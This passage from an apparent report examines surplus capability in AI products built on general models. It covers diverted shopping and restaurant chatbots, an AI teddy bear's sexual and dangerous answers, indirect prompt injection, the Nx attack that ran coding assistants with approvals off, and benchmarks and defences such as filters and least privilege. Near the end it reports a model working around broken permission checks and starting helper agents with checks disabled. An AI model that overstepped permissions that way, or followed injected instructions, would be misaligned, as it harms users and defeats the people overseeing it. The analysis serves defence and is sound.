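The best-documented case of users diverting a product to other uses is Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, which the company renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Amazon says Rufus uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model. In late 2025, according to Fast Company, people on Reddit figured out that Rufus used Claude. They claimed that Amazon used a simple keyword filter to block general questions, and that they could get past it and use Claude for free.

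Fast Company describes the result as unrestricted access. *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*, from Tom's Hardware, reports less success than its headline suggests. Its reporters got one off-topic answer, and most of their later attempts failed. Rufus uses several models, so some requests may not have reached Claude. Amazon may also have tightened its filter by then.

Rufus also gave harmful answers. In one test, it refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but then listed places to get dangerous chemicals. In another, it suggested ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. Amazon's restrictions failed to stop two answers that a shopping assistant has no reason to give, even though they blocked an ordinary shopping request.

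Similar reports go back further. The security company Lasso found in July 2024 that Rufus would answer almost any question. 404 Media's *Amazon's Hidden Chatbot Recommends Nazi Books and Lies About Amazon Working Conditions* describes how an Amazon chatbot for searching customer reviews also wrote a job application letter with invented work experience. So several separate groups have got Amazon's assistants to do work unrelated to shopping. Measuring how often an ordinary user would succeed would take controlled tests. There is no good evidence that anyone had unlimited use of Claude.

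The evidence conflicts on whether Pepper, the customer service bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, can write code. In March 2026 a viral post appeared to show Pepper writing software. A Chipotle spokeswoman said the image was fake and that Pepper doesn't use generative AI and can't write code. In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that one developer had worked out how Pepper's chat window communicates with its server, and that another had used this to build a programming assistant on top of Pepper. Chipotle then changed its product to block the connection.

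A bot with no generative AI could not have powered a programming assistant, so either Chipotle's statement was wrong or out of date, or the assistant never did what its makers advertised. Gizmodo treats Pepper's programming ability as a fact, but also says that Pepper runs on Amelia, an older kind of conversation software, not ChatGPT. Chipotle's change to the interface suggests that outsiders were connecting to it, but doesn't show what they got back. It is therefore reasonably well established that people used Pepper's interface in a way Chipotle hadn't intended, but not that Pepper wrote programs for them.

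The evidence for a similar story about McDonald's is even weaker. Posts claimed that the chain's assistant would fix faulty code, and many of them offered the same image as proof. A person familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal inquiry had found no evidence of this and that the company believed the screenshots were fraudulent. The denial rests on one unnamed source, but it is still better supported than the claim.

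Two other incidents often appear in the same lists but aren't evidence about surplus capability. In 2023, a visitor to a Chevrolet dealership's website instructed its sales bot to agree with everything he said, and got it to "agree" to sell him a $76,000 car for one dollar. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund that the airline didn't offer. Both bots were talking about their own company's products, and a model that knew only about car prices or air fares could have made the same mistakes.

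### A teddy bear with an adult's general knowledge

U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested three AI toys in 2025. In the group's annual toy report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) found the most serious problems in Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose a different model on FoloToy's website.

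With GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where they might find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes also advised them to ask an adult. When the testers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained how to light a match. Its responses were worse in longer conversations, lasting ten minutes to an hour, where Kumma, again with GPT-4o, discussed sex in explicit detail and raised sexual subjects that the testers hadn't mentioned.

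The testers were adults looking for failures, and they concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. They also present their results as a sample, since the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions. The report is good evidence that Kumma could do these things, but not of how often it would do them with a child.

The other two toys did better. Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio (unrelated to xAI's model of the same name), refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, usually told testers to ask a grown-up. It mostly didn't remember earlier messages, so they couldn't lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject. Grok and Miko 3 also seem to rely at least partly on OpenAI's models, though neither company makes clear which ones. If so, much of the difference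 probably comes from what the companies built around the models.

Miko 3 also revealed surplus capability when nobody was trying to use it. The toy sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players of 17 and over. When a tester who had set the user's age to five asked it to dance, it explained how players celebrate in the game. Miko 3 never described the violence, so the harm was trivial, but it could not have given this explanation if its software had contained no information about shooting games.

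Mattel's Hello Barbie, which went on sale in 2015, was one such toy. It sent a child's words to a server, where software chose a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. Because the doll could say only those lines, there was no risk of improvised answers, but other risks remained. Mattel withdrew it after complaints about hacking and privacy.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025, a few days after PIRG published its findings. An OpenAI spokesperson said FoloToy had violated OpenAI's policies (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy withdrew its toys and announced a company-wide safety audit, but resumed sales before the end of the month (eNCA, *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*). Futurism found that the owner's website now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which suggests that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Gizmodo noted that FoloToy's site still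 described its toys as running on GPT-4o.

A suspension by OpenAI could not have solved the whole problem, because the instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral's model and FoloToy already let customers change models with a few clicks. Any general model that can hold a conversation with a child will also have ordinary knowledge about homes, including roughly where people keep knives. The sexual material is a clearer case of unneeded capability, because no conversation that a children's toy needs to have depends on it.

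OpenAI had reason to leave that material in GPT-4o because it built the model mainly for adults, who have legitimate questions about sex. OpenAI told PIRG that children under 13 may not use its models, but it lets other companies put the models in toys for those children, provided the companies keep minors safe. A developer can train a model to avoid answers that are dangerous to everyone, but only the deployer knows that the user is five years old.

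### When outsiders give the instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the system will read later, such as a web page, an email or a product review, rather than typing them into the chat. An innocent user then asks the system to do something that involves reading it. The model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens, and may follow the attacker's text as though it came from the user. Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) and demonstrated the attack on the version of Microsoft's Bing that used GPT-4.

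Strangers can attack a model that reads invoices by putting instructions in the documents they send. A fraudulent invoice could contain an instruction to report a different bank account number. If the model can only fill in a form that an employee checks, the employee may notice the change, but if it can also make payments, the attacker may get the money before anyone looks.

Shopping assistants also read text written by strangers. The security company Tenable reported in September 2024 that manipulated reviews or product descriptions could sway what Amazon's assistant Rufus told customers, though Tenable sells security products and so has an interest in finding such problems. This kind of prompt injection doesn't need surplus capability, because Rufus is meant to recommend products. Surplus capability helps an attacker who wants something a narrower model couldn't produce, such as a program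 or a convincing letter to the customer.

The largest documented case of outsiders using other people's AI systems is the August 2025 attack on Nx, a tool for building software with about six million installations a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* is the company's own account. Attackers exploited a flaw in an automated check that Nx ran on the titles of proposed code changes, stole the key for releasing new versions, and published infected versions for four hours. When a programmer installed one, it searched the computer for passwords and other secrets and posted them publicly on GitHub, a website where programmers store code.

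The infected versions also looked for AI programming assistants on the victim's computer. If they found Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Amazon's Q, they started it with its usual requests for approval switched off and told it to list files that might be valuable. The malicious software was already running on the computer and instructed the assistant directly, so this wasn't strictly an indirect prompt injection. But the result was similar, in that an attacker used a system the victim had installed for another purpose.

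It didn't work very well. GitGuardian (2025), a company that detects leaked passwords, counted 366 systems on which the attackers tried to use an AI assistant, and only 95 produced the list. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* explains why the attempts failed. Some assistants had not been set up properly, or belonged to an account that had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its requests failed because it could only read files in the current project. Many of the searches that did run looked only in Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files.

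In Wiz's sample, the roughly 20,000 files that the attackers obtained with AI's help contained fewer than 100 working secrets. The whole attack exposed more than 2,000. By those counts, the AI assistants contributed less than a twentieth of the secrets, and ordinary malicious code contributed the rest. The attackers did the most damage by making thousands of private code repositories public, using GitHub keys that the ordinary code had stolen.

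Wiz suggests that the attackers tried AI because it is flexible and may escape detection. A conventional program needs exact rules for what to look for, which security software can learn to recognise. A request in plain English is easier to change, and the attackers rewrote theirs at least twice in a few hours. But they couldn't rely on the assistant to do what they asked.

### One model behind many products

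Attackers can also exploit flaws that products inherit from a shared model. Bommasani and colleagues called such a model a "single point of failure". Their example was data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious text in the model's training data.

Kumma, a teddy bear with an OpenAI model inside, is a small documented case of a product inheriting a weakness from its model. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may weaken as the exchange grows. Three months later, Murray and colleagues found the same pattern in Kumma, which gave fairly cautious answers at first and explicit ones later in a conversation. Miko 3 didn't show the problem because its conversations were so short. A model's weakness is therefore present in every product built on it, but does more harm in some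 than in others.

Sharing a model can make failures happen together without changing their average number. Suppose 100 shops each run an assistant, and each model has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of developing a serious flaw in a year. With 100 unrelated models, an average of one shop a year has a serious flaw, and there is a 63% chance that at least one does. With one shared model, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no shop has a flaw and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

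The example leaves out two opposing effects. A flaw that lets an attacker into 100 shops is worth far more to them than a flaw that lets them into one, so more people will look for it. But the 100 shops also share the developer's testing and fixes. Those fixes only reach deployers who adopt the new version, and the many copies of an open-weight model on private servers don't get them automatically.

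Bommasani and colleagues used the term "function creep" for the use of a model beyond the purposes its makers foresaw. Their example was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP also learned a good deal about faces, because many captions are about people. OpenAI declared face recognition and surveillance outside the model's intended use, but that didn't remove the ability, and other researchers showed that CLIP could be adapted to recognise faces.

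Function creep can happen without an attacker, when a deployer finds a new use for something it already has. Our shop might first use its assistant to answer questions about returns. A manager might then ask the same model to guess from the conversations which customers are dishonest. The model can produce such guesses, so the shop needs no new contract or software, and possibly nobody reviews whether the guesses are fair or lawful. If the model could only track parcels, the manager would have had to start a new project and justify it.

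### Abilities that safety training misses

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training can't cover every subject, language and format that a model learned from its original training text. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt showed that GPT-4 and an early version of Claude answered requests in an unusual text encoding that they would have refused in plain English. The models had learned to read the encoding, but their safety training apparently contained too few examples of it.

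Developers have had three years to deal with that particular weakness, but later evidence points to the same kind of gap. OpenAI's statement about long conversations is one example. The Nx attack is another, because the assistants' refusals depended partly on wording. The assistants refused more often when the attackers described the task as an authorised security test, although the task, searching somebody's computer for interesting files, was much the same. The models seem to have reacted more to signs of an attack than to the search itself.

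An ability that a product doesn't need can still have strong safeguards. The shop's staff will test hundreds of questions about parcels and probably none about chemistry, but the model's developers work hard to prevent it from helping with poisons and weapons. The safeguards against dangerous chemistry questions may therefore be stronger than those against almost anything else a customer could type, even though the shop has no use for chemistry.

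Harmless abilities are different. A developer has no reason to train a model to refuse ordinary programming questions, since programmers are among its best customers. Safety training therefore won't stop the model from giving free programming help, and a shop that doesn't want to provide it has to rely on its own instructions and filters. This may be why diverted products so often end up writing programs. The sexual material in Kumma was a similar case, because it was acceptable in most of the model's other uses.

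### Ability, access and permission

The harm an ability can do depends on who can access it and what the system is allowed to do, as in the earlier example of the order records. The following table applies this to the cases above.

| Case | Ability involved | Did the product need it? | What made it matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus answering general questions | Broad knowledge and writing | Only part of it | A text box that accepted any question |
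| Kumma talking about sex | Knowledge of adult subjects | No | A child as the intended user |
| Kumma saying where knives are | Everyday knowledge of homes | Largely yes | A child as the intended user |
| Reviews swaying Rufus | Reading and recommending | Yes | Text from strangers, and customers' trust |
| AI assistants in the Nx attack | Finding files | Yes | Permission to read the whole computer |
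| The one-dollar car | Replying to a customer | Yes | The dealership's name on the bot |

Removing unneeded abilities would have made the most difference to Rufus's general answers and Kumma's sexual conversations. It would have made hardly any difference to the Nx attack, because a programming assistant that couldn't find files would be useless to programmers. A limit on permissions, rather than abilities, stopped some of the attack's file searches, because Gemini could read only the current project.

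The table also suggests why the cases with surplus abilities have done less damage so far than one might fear. Neither Rufus in these reports nor Kumma could do much except talk. The Nx assistants could do a great deal, but the abilities involved were ones their owners wanted. The most dangerous products combine broad surplus abilities with broad permissions, for example an office assistant that reads incoming email, writes and runs programs, and can send money. An attacker who got control of it could use any of the model's abilities, including ones its owner had never thought of.

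### What does a misuser gain?

Anyone who wants a general model to write a program or answer a chemistry question can usually go to the developer's own chatbot. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, offers a way to think about this. It covers models with openly released weights and argues that critics should measure marginal risk, the risk that such a model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst first describes the threat, then the risk and defences that would exist anyway, and finally what the new technology adds and how easily people could defend against it.

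The same reasoning works for a product built on a general model. Let N be the number of people who try to get a harmful answer from the product, s the share who succeed, and r the share of those successes that the person could easily have had elsewhere. The number of harmful answers that the product adds is:

N × s × (1 − r)

Two products with the same failure rate can have very different marginal risks, as some invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 adults try to get a harmful answer from a shop's assistant and 10% succeed. If 95% of those who succeed could have got the same answer from a public chatbot or a search engine, the assistant adds five harmful answers, not 100. Suppose 1,000 young children lead a toy into an unsuitable subject, and the toy also fails 10% of the time. Most five-year-olds can't type a question into ChatGPT, so only 10% of the children who get a harmful answer might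 have been able to get it elsewhere, and the toy adds 90 harmful answers. Murray and colleagues make the related point that an AI toy may be one of the first ways a young child gets information from the internet.

For an adult, the clearest gain from diverting a product to other tasks is free use. One of the developers behind the Chipotle tool told Gizmodo that programmers wanted far more AI than they could afford, and subscriptions to Anthropic's programming assistant start at $20 a month. The deployer pays for the tokens, but a legitimate program hardly poses more risk to society because a restaurant's chatbot wrote it. The misuser also runs little legal risk if the lawyers Gizmodo quoted are right that merely asking a public chatbot off-topic questions is very unlikely to count as criminal hacking. The lawyers were more worried about the published instructions for doing the same to other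 companies' bots.

Anonymity is a more serious advantage, but not every product offers it. Amazon ties Rufus to each customer's shopping activity, so a request for dangerous chemicals would be recorded alongside the customer's own purchases. On a shop's public website, people may be able to use the chat window without giving a name. The model's developer usually knows even less than the shop about who is asking, because the requests arrive through the shop's account, mixed with those of thousands of other customers.

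That arrangement also makes it harder for the developer to act against a misuser. If a ChatGPT user keeps asking for something dangerous, OpenAI can close that person's account. If the requests come through a deployer, OpenAI may only be able to block the deployer, as it did with FoloToy, which cuts off the deployer's other customers too. A developer could ask deployers to attach an anonymous code to each customer's requests so that it can tell customers apart, but this works only if deployers do so and keep blocked customers from opening new accounts.

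Monitoring may also be weaker. OpenAI says it monitors its services for violations and offers deployers tools that detect harmful content. PIRG could not establish whether toy companies are required to use these tools or actually use them. In Kumma's case, OpenAI announced the suspension only after a consumer group had published its tests. OpenAI may have had other information, but this timing doesn't suggest that its monitoring had caught the problem in time.

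The deployer's restrictions limit these gains. Most of the Tom's Hardware reporters' attempts to misuse Rufus failed, and a serious misuser would find it quicker to use a public chatbot or download an open-weight model, which nobody monitors. Deliberate misuse by competent adults therefore probably adds little to the overall danger from general models. The stronger concerns are about people who have no easy alternative, such as young children, and people who didn't choose to ask anything, such as victims of indirect prompt injection.

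Attackers of the latter kind gain access to the victim's files and permissions, which they couldn't get by using a model directly. For them, AI should be compared with ordinary malicious software. In the Nx attack, AI added little to what ordinary code could do, as fewer than one in twenty of the stolen secrets came from the AI. But that was an early attempt with the assistants of 2025, and the attackers were still changing their instructions to the assistants during the attack, so the low yield is a poor guide to what a practised attacker could do with a later assistant.

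### Do stronger models resist manipulation better?

If more capable models are better at noticing attempts to deceive them, a deployer who picks a weaker model to avoid unneeded capability might end up with a product that is easier to attack. The refusals in the Nx attack show that models can recognise some malicious requests, which GitGuardian calls an unintentional but valuable defence. But the refusals don't show that capability was the reason, because Claude and Gemini come from different companies with different safety training.

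Better evidence comes from tests that varied how long a model could reason. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let two of the company's reasoning models use more computation on each answer. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although there were important exceptions. OpenAI was testing its own models and sells reasoning by the token, so independent confirmation would be useful.

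Other results point the opposite way. *AgentDojo* (2024), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, tested indirect prompt injections on assistants that handled tasks such as email and banking. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting the instructions. Similarly, Wei and his co-authors had noticed that GPT-3.5 was safe from requests in the unusual encoding mainly because it couldn't read them.

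These findings can all be true, because capability helps a model recognise attacks but also helps it carry out the ones it misses. Which effect is larger depends on the safety training and on what the product lets the model do. If our shop's assistant can only write text, choosing a weaker model might do little harm, because a successful attacker would get a poor program or a clumsy letter. But if the assistant can issue refunds, a weaker model may cost the shop more than it saves, because even a weak model can send a refund to the wrong account.

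## Can instructions, filters and permissions hold a model to its task?

A shop that worries about misuse can keep the model it rents and restrict it from outside instead of picking a weaker one. Instructions limit what the model tries to do, filters limit what text enters and leaves it, and permissions limit what its output can cause.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to write his programming homework. The system prompt may lead the model to decline. If it doesn't, a filter can still block the request or the program the model writes. Permissions can't stop the model from writing the program, but they can prevent any program it writes from running on the shop's computers. None of these restraints changes the model's weights, so the model can still program if a restraint fails.

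### Instructions

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well a system prompt can confine a model to its task. They wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper, a medical appointment scheduler and a human resources helper. Each prompt listed what the assistant should do and what it must refuse, with rules for resisting manipulation and examples of good refusals. These prompts were more careful than many of the real ones that Zhang and colleagues examined.

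Lei and colleagues put 20 open-weight models in these roles. They sent each assistant 50 proper requests and 3,351 off-topic exam questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Then they had a language model rewrite every exam question to look like a request the assistant was meant to handle. At our shop, for example, a customer might say that the chemistry set he is returning came with a quiz card, and ask which answer is right. About 99% of the rewritten questions they checked still had the same answer.

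The score combines helpfulness with restraint. If A is the percentage of proper requests the model accepts, D the percentage of direct off-topic questions it refuses, and G the percentage of disguised ones it refuses, then:

R = (D + G)/2

Score = 2AR/(A + R)

Qwen-3 235B, a large open model, had A = 99.05, D = 99.32 and G = 28.70, which gives R = 64.01 and a score of 77.77. A model can therefore score fairly well while answering more than 70% of the disguised questions. The table gives English results in percentages, with six closed models at the bottom.

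| Model | Proper requests accepted | Direct questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
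| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |

Lei and colleagues state that three large open models (Qwen-3 235B, Llama-3.3 70B and Gemma-3 27B) failed to refuse 12.24% of direct questions and 70.72% of disguised ones on average. The second figure seems to be a mistake. Their results show that the refusal rate fell by 70.72 percentage points, which means the three models failed to refuse about 83% of the disguised questions. The 12 open models in the main comparison failed to refuse about 30% of direct questions and 74% of disguised ones on average. Disguising the questions also sharply reduced refusals in Chinese and Hindi.

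Mistral 24B has the best score of the 12, but it refused more than a quarter of proper requests, too many for a shop to accept. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but an attacker can keep trying. If each disguised question has a 4.8% chance of getting an answer from Claude Opus 4.1, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Lei and colleagues also got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer off-topic questions by rewording them further, but did not disclose the method.

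Once a model has answered one question it should have refused, it is more likely to answer others. In a follow-up test with the human resources helper, Lei and colleagues first sent each model a disguised question that it was likely to answer, and then sent the others. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on direct questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. The initial 68.9% was surprisingly high, because the same model refused only 4.2% of disguised questions on average across all 21 roles. The role and its prompt evidently matter a great deal, so a shop can't assume that somebody else's result applies to its own assistant.

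Lei and colleagues argue that a model that can't refuse an obviously off-topic question can't be trusted with subtler rules. That is reasonable for business rules. But almost all the questions were harmless, and developers separately train models to refuse dangerous requests, so the results are weak evidence of whether a customer could get a recipe for poison.

### Reminding the model

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence after the customer's message. Lei and colleagues tried a reminder to disregard the text above and return to the system prompt. They also tried asking the model to restate the customer's message as briefly as possible before responding, which removes some of the disguise. The reminder raised the score by up to 41 points and the restatement by up to 23, both with Llama-3.3 70B. This table shows the reminder's effect on five models in English.

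| Model | Proper requests accepted, before and after | Disguised questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% → 86.2% | 24.0% → 96.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% |

For Llama, the reminder's benefit far outweighs its drawback. The model could apparently already recognise off-topic questions, since one extra sentence was enough to make it refuse most of them. But with the same sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43% of proper requests, and Mistral 24B's acceptance of proper requests in Chinese fell from 75% to 30%. A shop would have to test the reminder on its own model, in every language its customers use.

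Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, blame the training that makes models helpful, which works against any instruction to withhold help. Their remedy is to compute the scores for each possible next token twice, once with the deployer's system prompt (z_s) and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" (z_d). The model then chooses its token using:

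z_s + α(z_s − z_d)

Setting α to 0 leaves the scores unchanged. If the word "Sorry" scores 5 with the shop's prompt and 2 with the default prompt, setting α to 1 raises its score to 8, which makes a refusal more likely. The method needs access to the token scores, so Dong and colleagues tested it on open-weight models.

On a sample of the *OffTopicEval* questions, Olmo-3.1-32B, the newest model Dong and colleagues tested, refused 50% of direct questions and 14% of disguised ones. With their method applied at α = 1, those rates rose to 76% and 22%, but the model's acceptance of proper requests fell from 80% to 66%. Acceptance fell for all five models in their results, although they write that it stays stable.

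### Is a smaller model easier to confine?

In the Qwen-3 family, larger models generally follow instructions better than smaller ones, although a deployer might expect a simpler model to be more obedient.

| Qwen-3 model | Proper requests accepted | Direct questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| 32B | 96.3% | 96.5% | 17.5% |
| 8B | 87.5% | 99.0% | 46.0% |
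| 4B | 98.5% | 59.6% | 9.1% |
| 1.7B | 81.6% | 18.5% | 1.0% |

The smallest models in the table are the hardest to confine. Above 8 billion weights, that pattern disappears. The 8B model refused more disguised questions than a model nearly 30 times its size, though it also refused more proper requests. Dong and colleagues found no clear benefit from size either. Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights all scored between 50 and 54, although the smallest reached that score by refusing almost half of the proper requests.

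Reasoning before answering didn't help on average. Across the seven Qwen-3 sizes that Lei and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, it lowered refusals of direct questions from 70% to 50%. OpenAI, by contrast, found that longer reasoning made its own models harder to attack. Results also varied widely between models of similar size. With reasoning, the 30B model refused 93% of disguised questions and the 32B model refused 4%.

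So a shop that rents a small model to reduce surplus depth may get an assistant that strays from its task more often. Straying, like weak resistance to attack, matters most if the assistant can act on the shop's records.

### Newer models with tools

No *OffTopicEval* scores seem to be public for the leading models of late 2026. More recent tests measure whether agents stay within limits on what they may touch. *AcademiClaw* (2026) scored six models on how well they stayed within their assigned workspace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 85 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 71 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 32. An older Gemini was among the best at refusing off-topic questions, so a developer whose models respect one kind of limit may not do as well on another.

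*ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks, each with and without a stated boundary. The agents crossed the boundary in an estimated 13% to 66% of the restricted runs, depending on the model. Automatic checks alone caught violations in only 4% to 32% of runs, and a judge with access to the full record of each run found the rest. The models' success rates ranged from 12% to 81%, and models with higher rates weren't reliably better at staying within the boundary. *AcademiClaw* similarly found little or no correlation between safety and the quality of the work. A deployer therefore can't infer from a model's ability how well it will follow instructions to stay in bounds.

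### Filters

A filter can catch what the instructions miss. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words, such as the one customers say Amazon used for Rufus, but a shop can't list every subject outside its business. An off-topic classifier instead compares each message with a description of the product's purpose.

Engineers need examples to train such a classifier, but a product that hasn't launched has no customer messages to use. Singapore's Government Technology Agency instead had GPT-4o generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off-topic, and trained small models on a fraction of the pairs (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024, *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*). Each model estimates the probability that a message is off-topic, and the deployer sets the threshold for blocking it. One ordinary graphics processor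 could check about 2,000 messages a minute.

On 17,201 invented pairs that it hadn't seen in training, the best classifier caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic messages and used without a filter, caught 97%, and 94% of its refusals were correct. If half of the test messages were off-topic, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1% of on-topic messages and GPT-4o wrongly refused about 6%.

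The classifier did worse on messages from other sources. When Chua and colleagues tested it on collections of harmful requests and attempts to get round safety rules, it caught between 68% and 83% of them. A second classifier, slightly less accurate on the invented data, caught 84% to 99%. The first classifier's near-perfect result on the invented data therefore partly reflects how similar the test messages were to the training messages. Chua and colleagues worked mainly in English, and they warn that real use may differ considerably from invented data.

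Even a low rate of false alarms affects many people. If a retailer larger than our shop gets 100,000 proper requests a day and its filter wrongly flags 2% of them, it refuses 2,000 customers a day. If it also gets 1,000 off-topic requests and the filter catches 99% of those, about two-thirds of the filter's 2,990 alarms are false. If an employee spends five minutes on each wrongly refused customer, that takes about 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time staff.

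The false alarms probably won't affect all customers equally either. A filter trained on tidy English questions is more likely to block a customer who writes in Polish, misspells the product and mentions a birthday. The retailer can raise the threshold to block fewer of these customers, but then more homework requests will get through.

Several later filters use the same idea. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* has a language model judge each message against a written description of the business, and its documentation uses customer support for an online shop as the example. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a help service for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. The service checks each message with a quick call to a language model before searching its documents, and its system prompt covers questions that pass this check but that the documents can't answer. *Fence*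 (2026) trains small filters separately for each product, and suggests that a bank could treat a request for computer code as an attack. Such products are hard to compare because, as Artificial Analysis notes, there is no common standard for evaluating them.

A filter can check actions as well as words. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* compares the tools an agent calls with what the user asked for. If someone asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also requests a list of bank accounts, the filter should flag the request. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, the filter caught 99.8% of bad calls when it ran on GPT-5, 98.6% on GPT-4.1 mini, and none on GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the older models. GPT-5 typically took about four seconds per check, which a customer waiting for an answer would notice.

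Using a filter alongside a system prompt helps most when the two fail on different messages. If a model misses 37% of disguised questions and a filter misses 32%, only 12% get past both, provided the failures are independent. Often they aren't, because a disguise that makes a chemistry question look like a question about returning a product can fool both. False alarms also add up, since each layer turns away some customers the other would have let through.

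### Permissions

Computer security has long dealt with programs that nobody can fully trust by limiting their permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. A program that prints payslips, for example, needs to read salaries but not change them. If it has only read access, a clerk who takes control of it can find out what colleagues earn but can't use it to give himself a raise.

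For a product built on a language model, this means leaving out tools the task doesn't need, making data read-only where possible, and requiring a fixed output format. The table applies this to our shop, with invented limits.

| Feature | What the system allows | Worst result if someone tricks the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages | One of three labels | A wrong label |
| Questions about parcels | Reading the logged-in customer's own orders | A false or off-topic answer |
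| Reading invoices | Filling in fixed fields, with an employee approving each payment | A wrong account number for the employee to catch |
| Refunds | Up to $50 per order without approval | A loss of $50 per order |

Ordinary software has to enforce limits on which data a model can retrieve. A system prompt can tell the model to show customers only their own orders, but a clever message may get it to show someone else's. If the order-search tool instead takes the customer's identity from the login and ignores any identity the model supplies, no message can make it return another customer's orders.

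A fixed output format tightly limits what a user can get out of a model. A choice among three labels carries at most log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A program of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits in its usual form, so a customer would need about 5,000 requests to extract it through the labels. But a single free-text "notes" field would remove this limit, and a shop can't answer its customers with only three labels.

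The expected loss from an attack is p × L, where p is the chance that it succeeds and L is the damage if it does. Instructions and filters reduce p, while permissions reduce L. Suppose a shop's assistant can issue refunds of up to $10,000 and its other defences stop 99% of attacks. The expected loss is then up to $100 per attack. If the shop limits refunds to $50, the expected loss can't exceed $50 per attack, even if every attack succeeds. Permissions therefore limit damage without reducing the model's ability, and the shop doesn't have to know in advance which of the model's abilities an attacker will use.

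Fritz (2025) argues in *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* that, where possible, guarantees that rule out an attack are preferable to tests. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make language models separate data from instructions, so the model's behaviour cannot yet be guaranteed. A guarantee about the order database is still possible, because ordinary software controls access to it.

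Permissions also protect against mistakes, which a filter looking for malicious text would miss. *SABER* (2026) tested programming agents in working project folders. In harmful runs, the most common cause was the agent misunderstanding the task (47.7%), followed by the agent following instructions planted by an attacker (25.4%). A read-only folder prevents the agent from changing the files in either case.

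A skilled model can sometimes get around a flawed permission check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models reports that, while trying to finish users' tasks, Mythos 5.1 in rare cases worked around broken permission checks and in very rare cases started helper agents with the checks switched off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Surplus hacking skill therefore makes it more important that permissions have no gaps, although a model with no tool for running code has little chance to use that skill.

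### One model under two names

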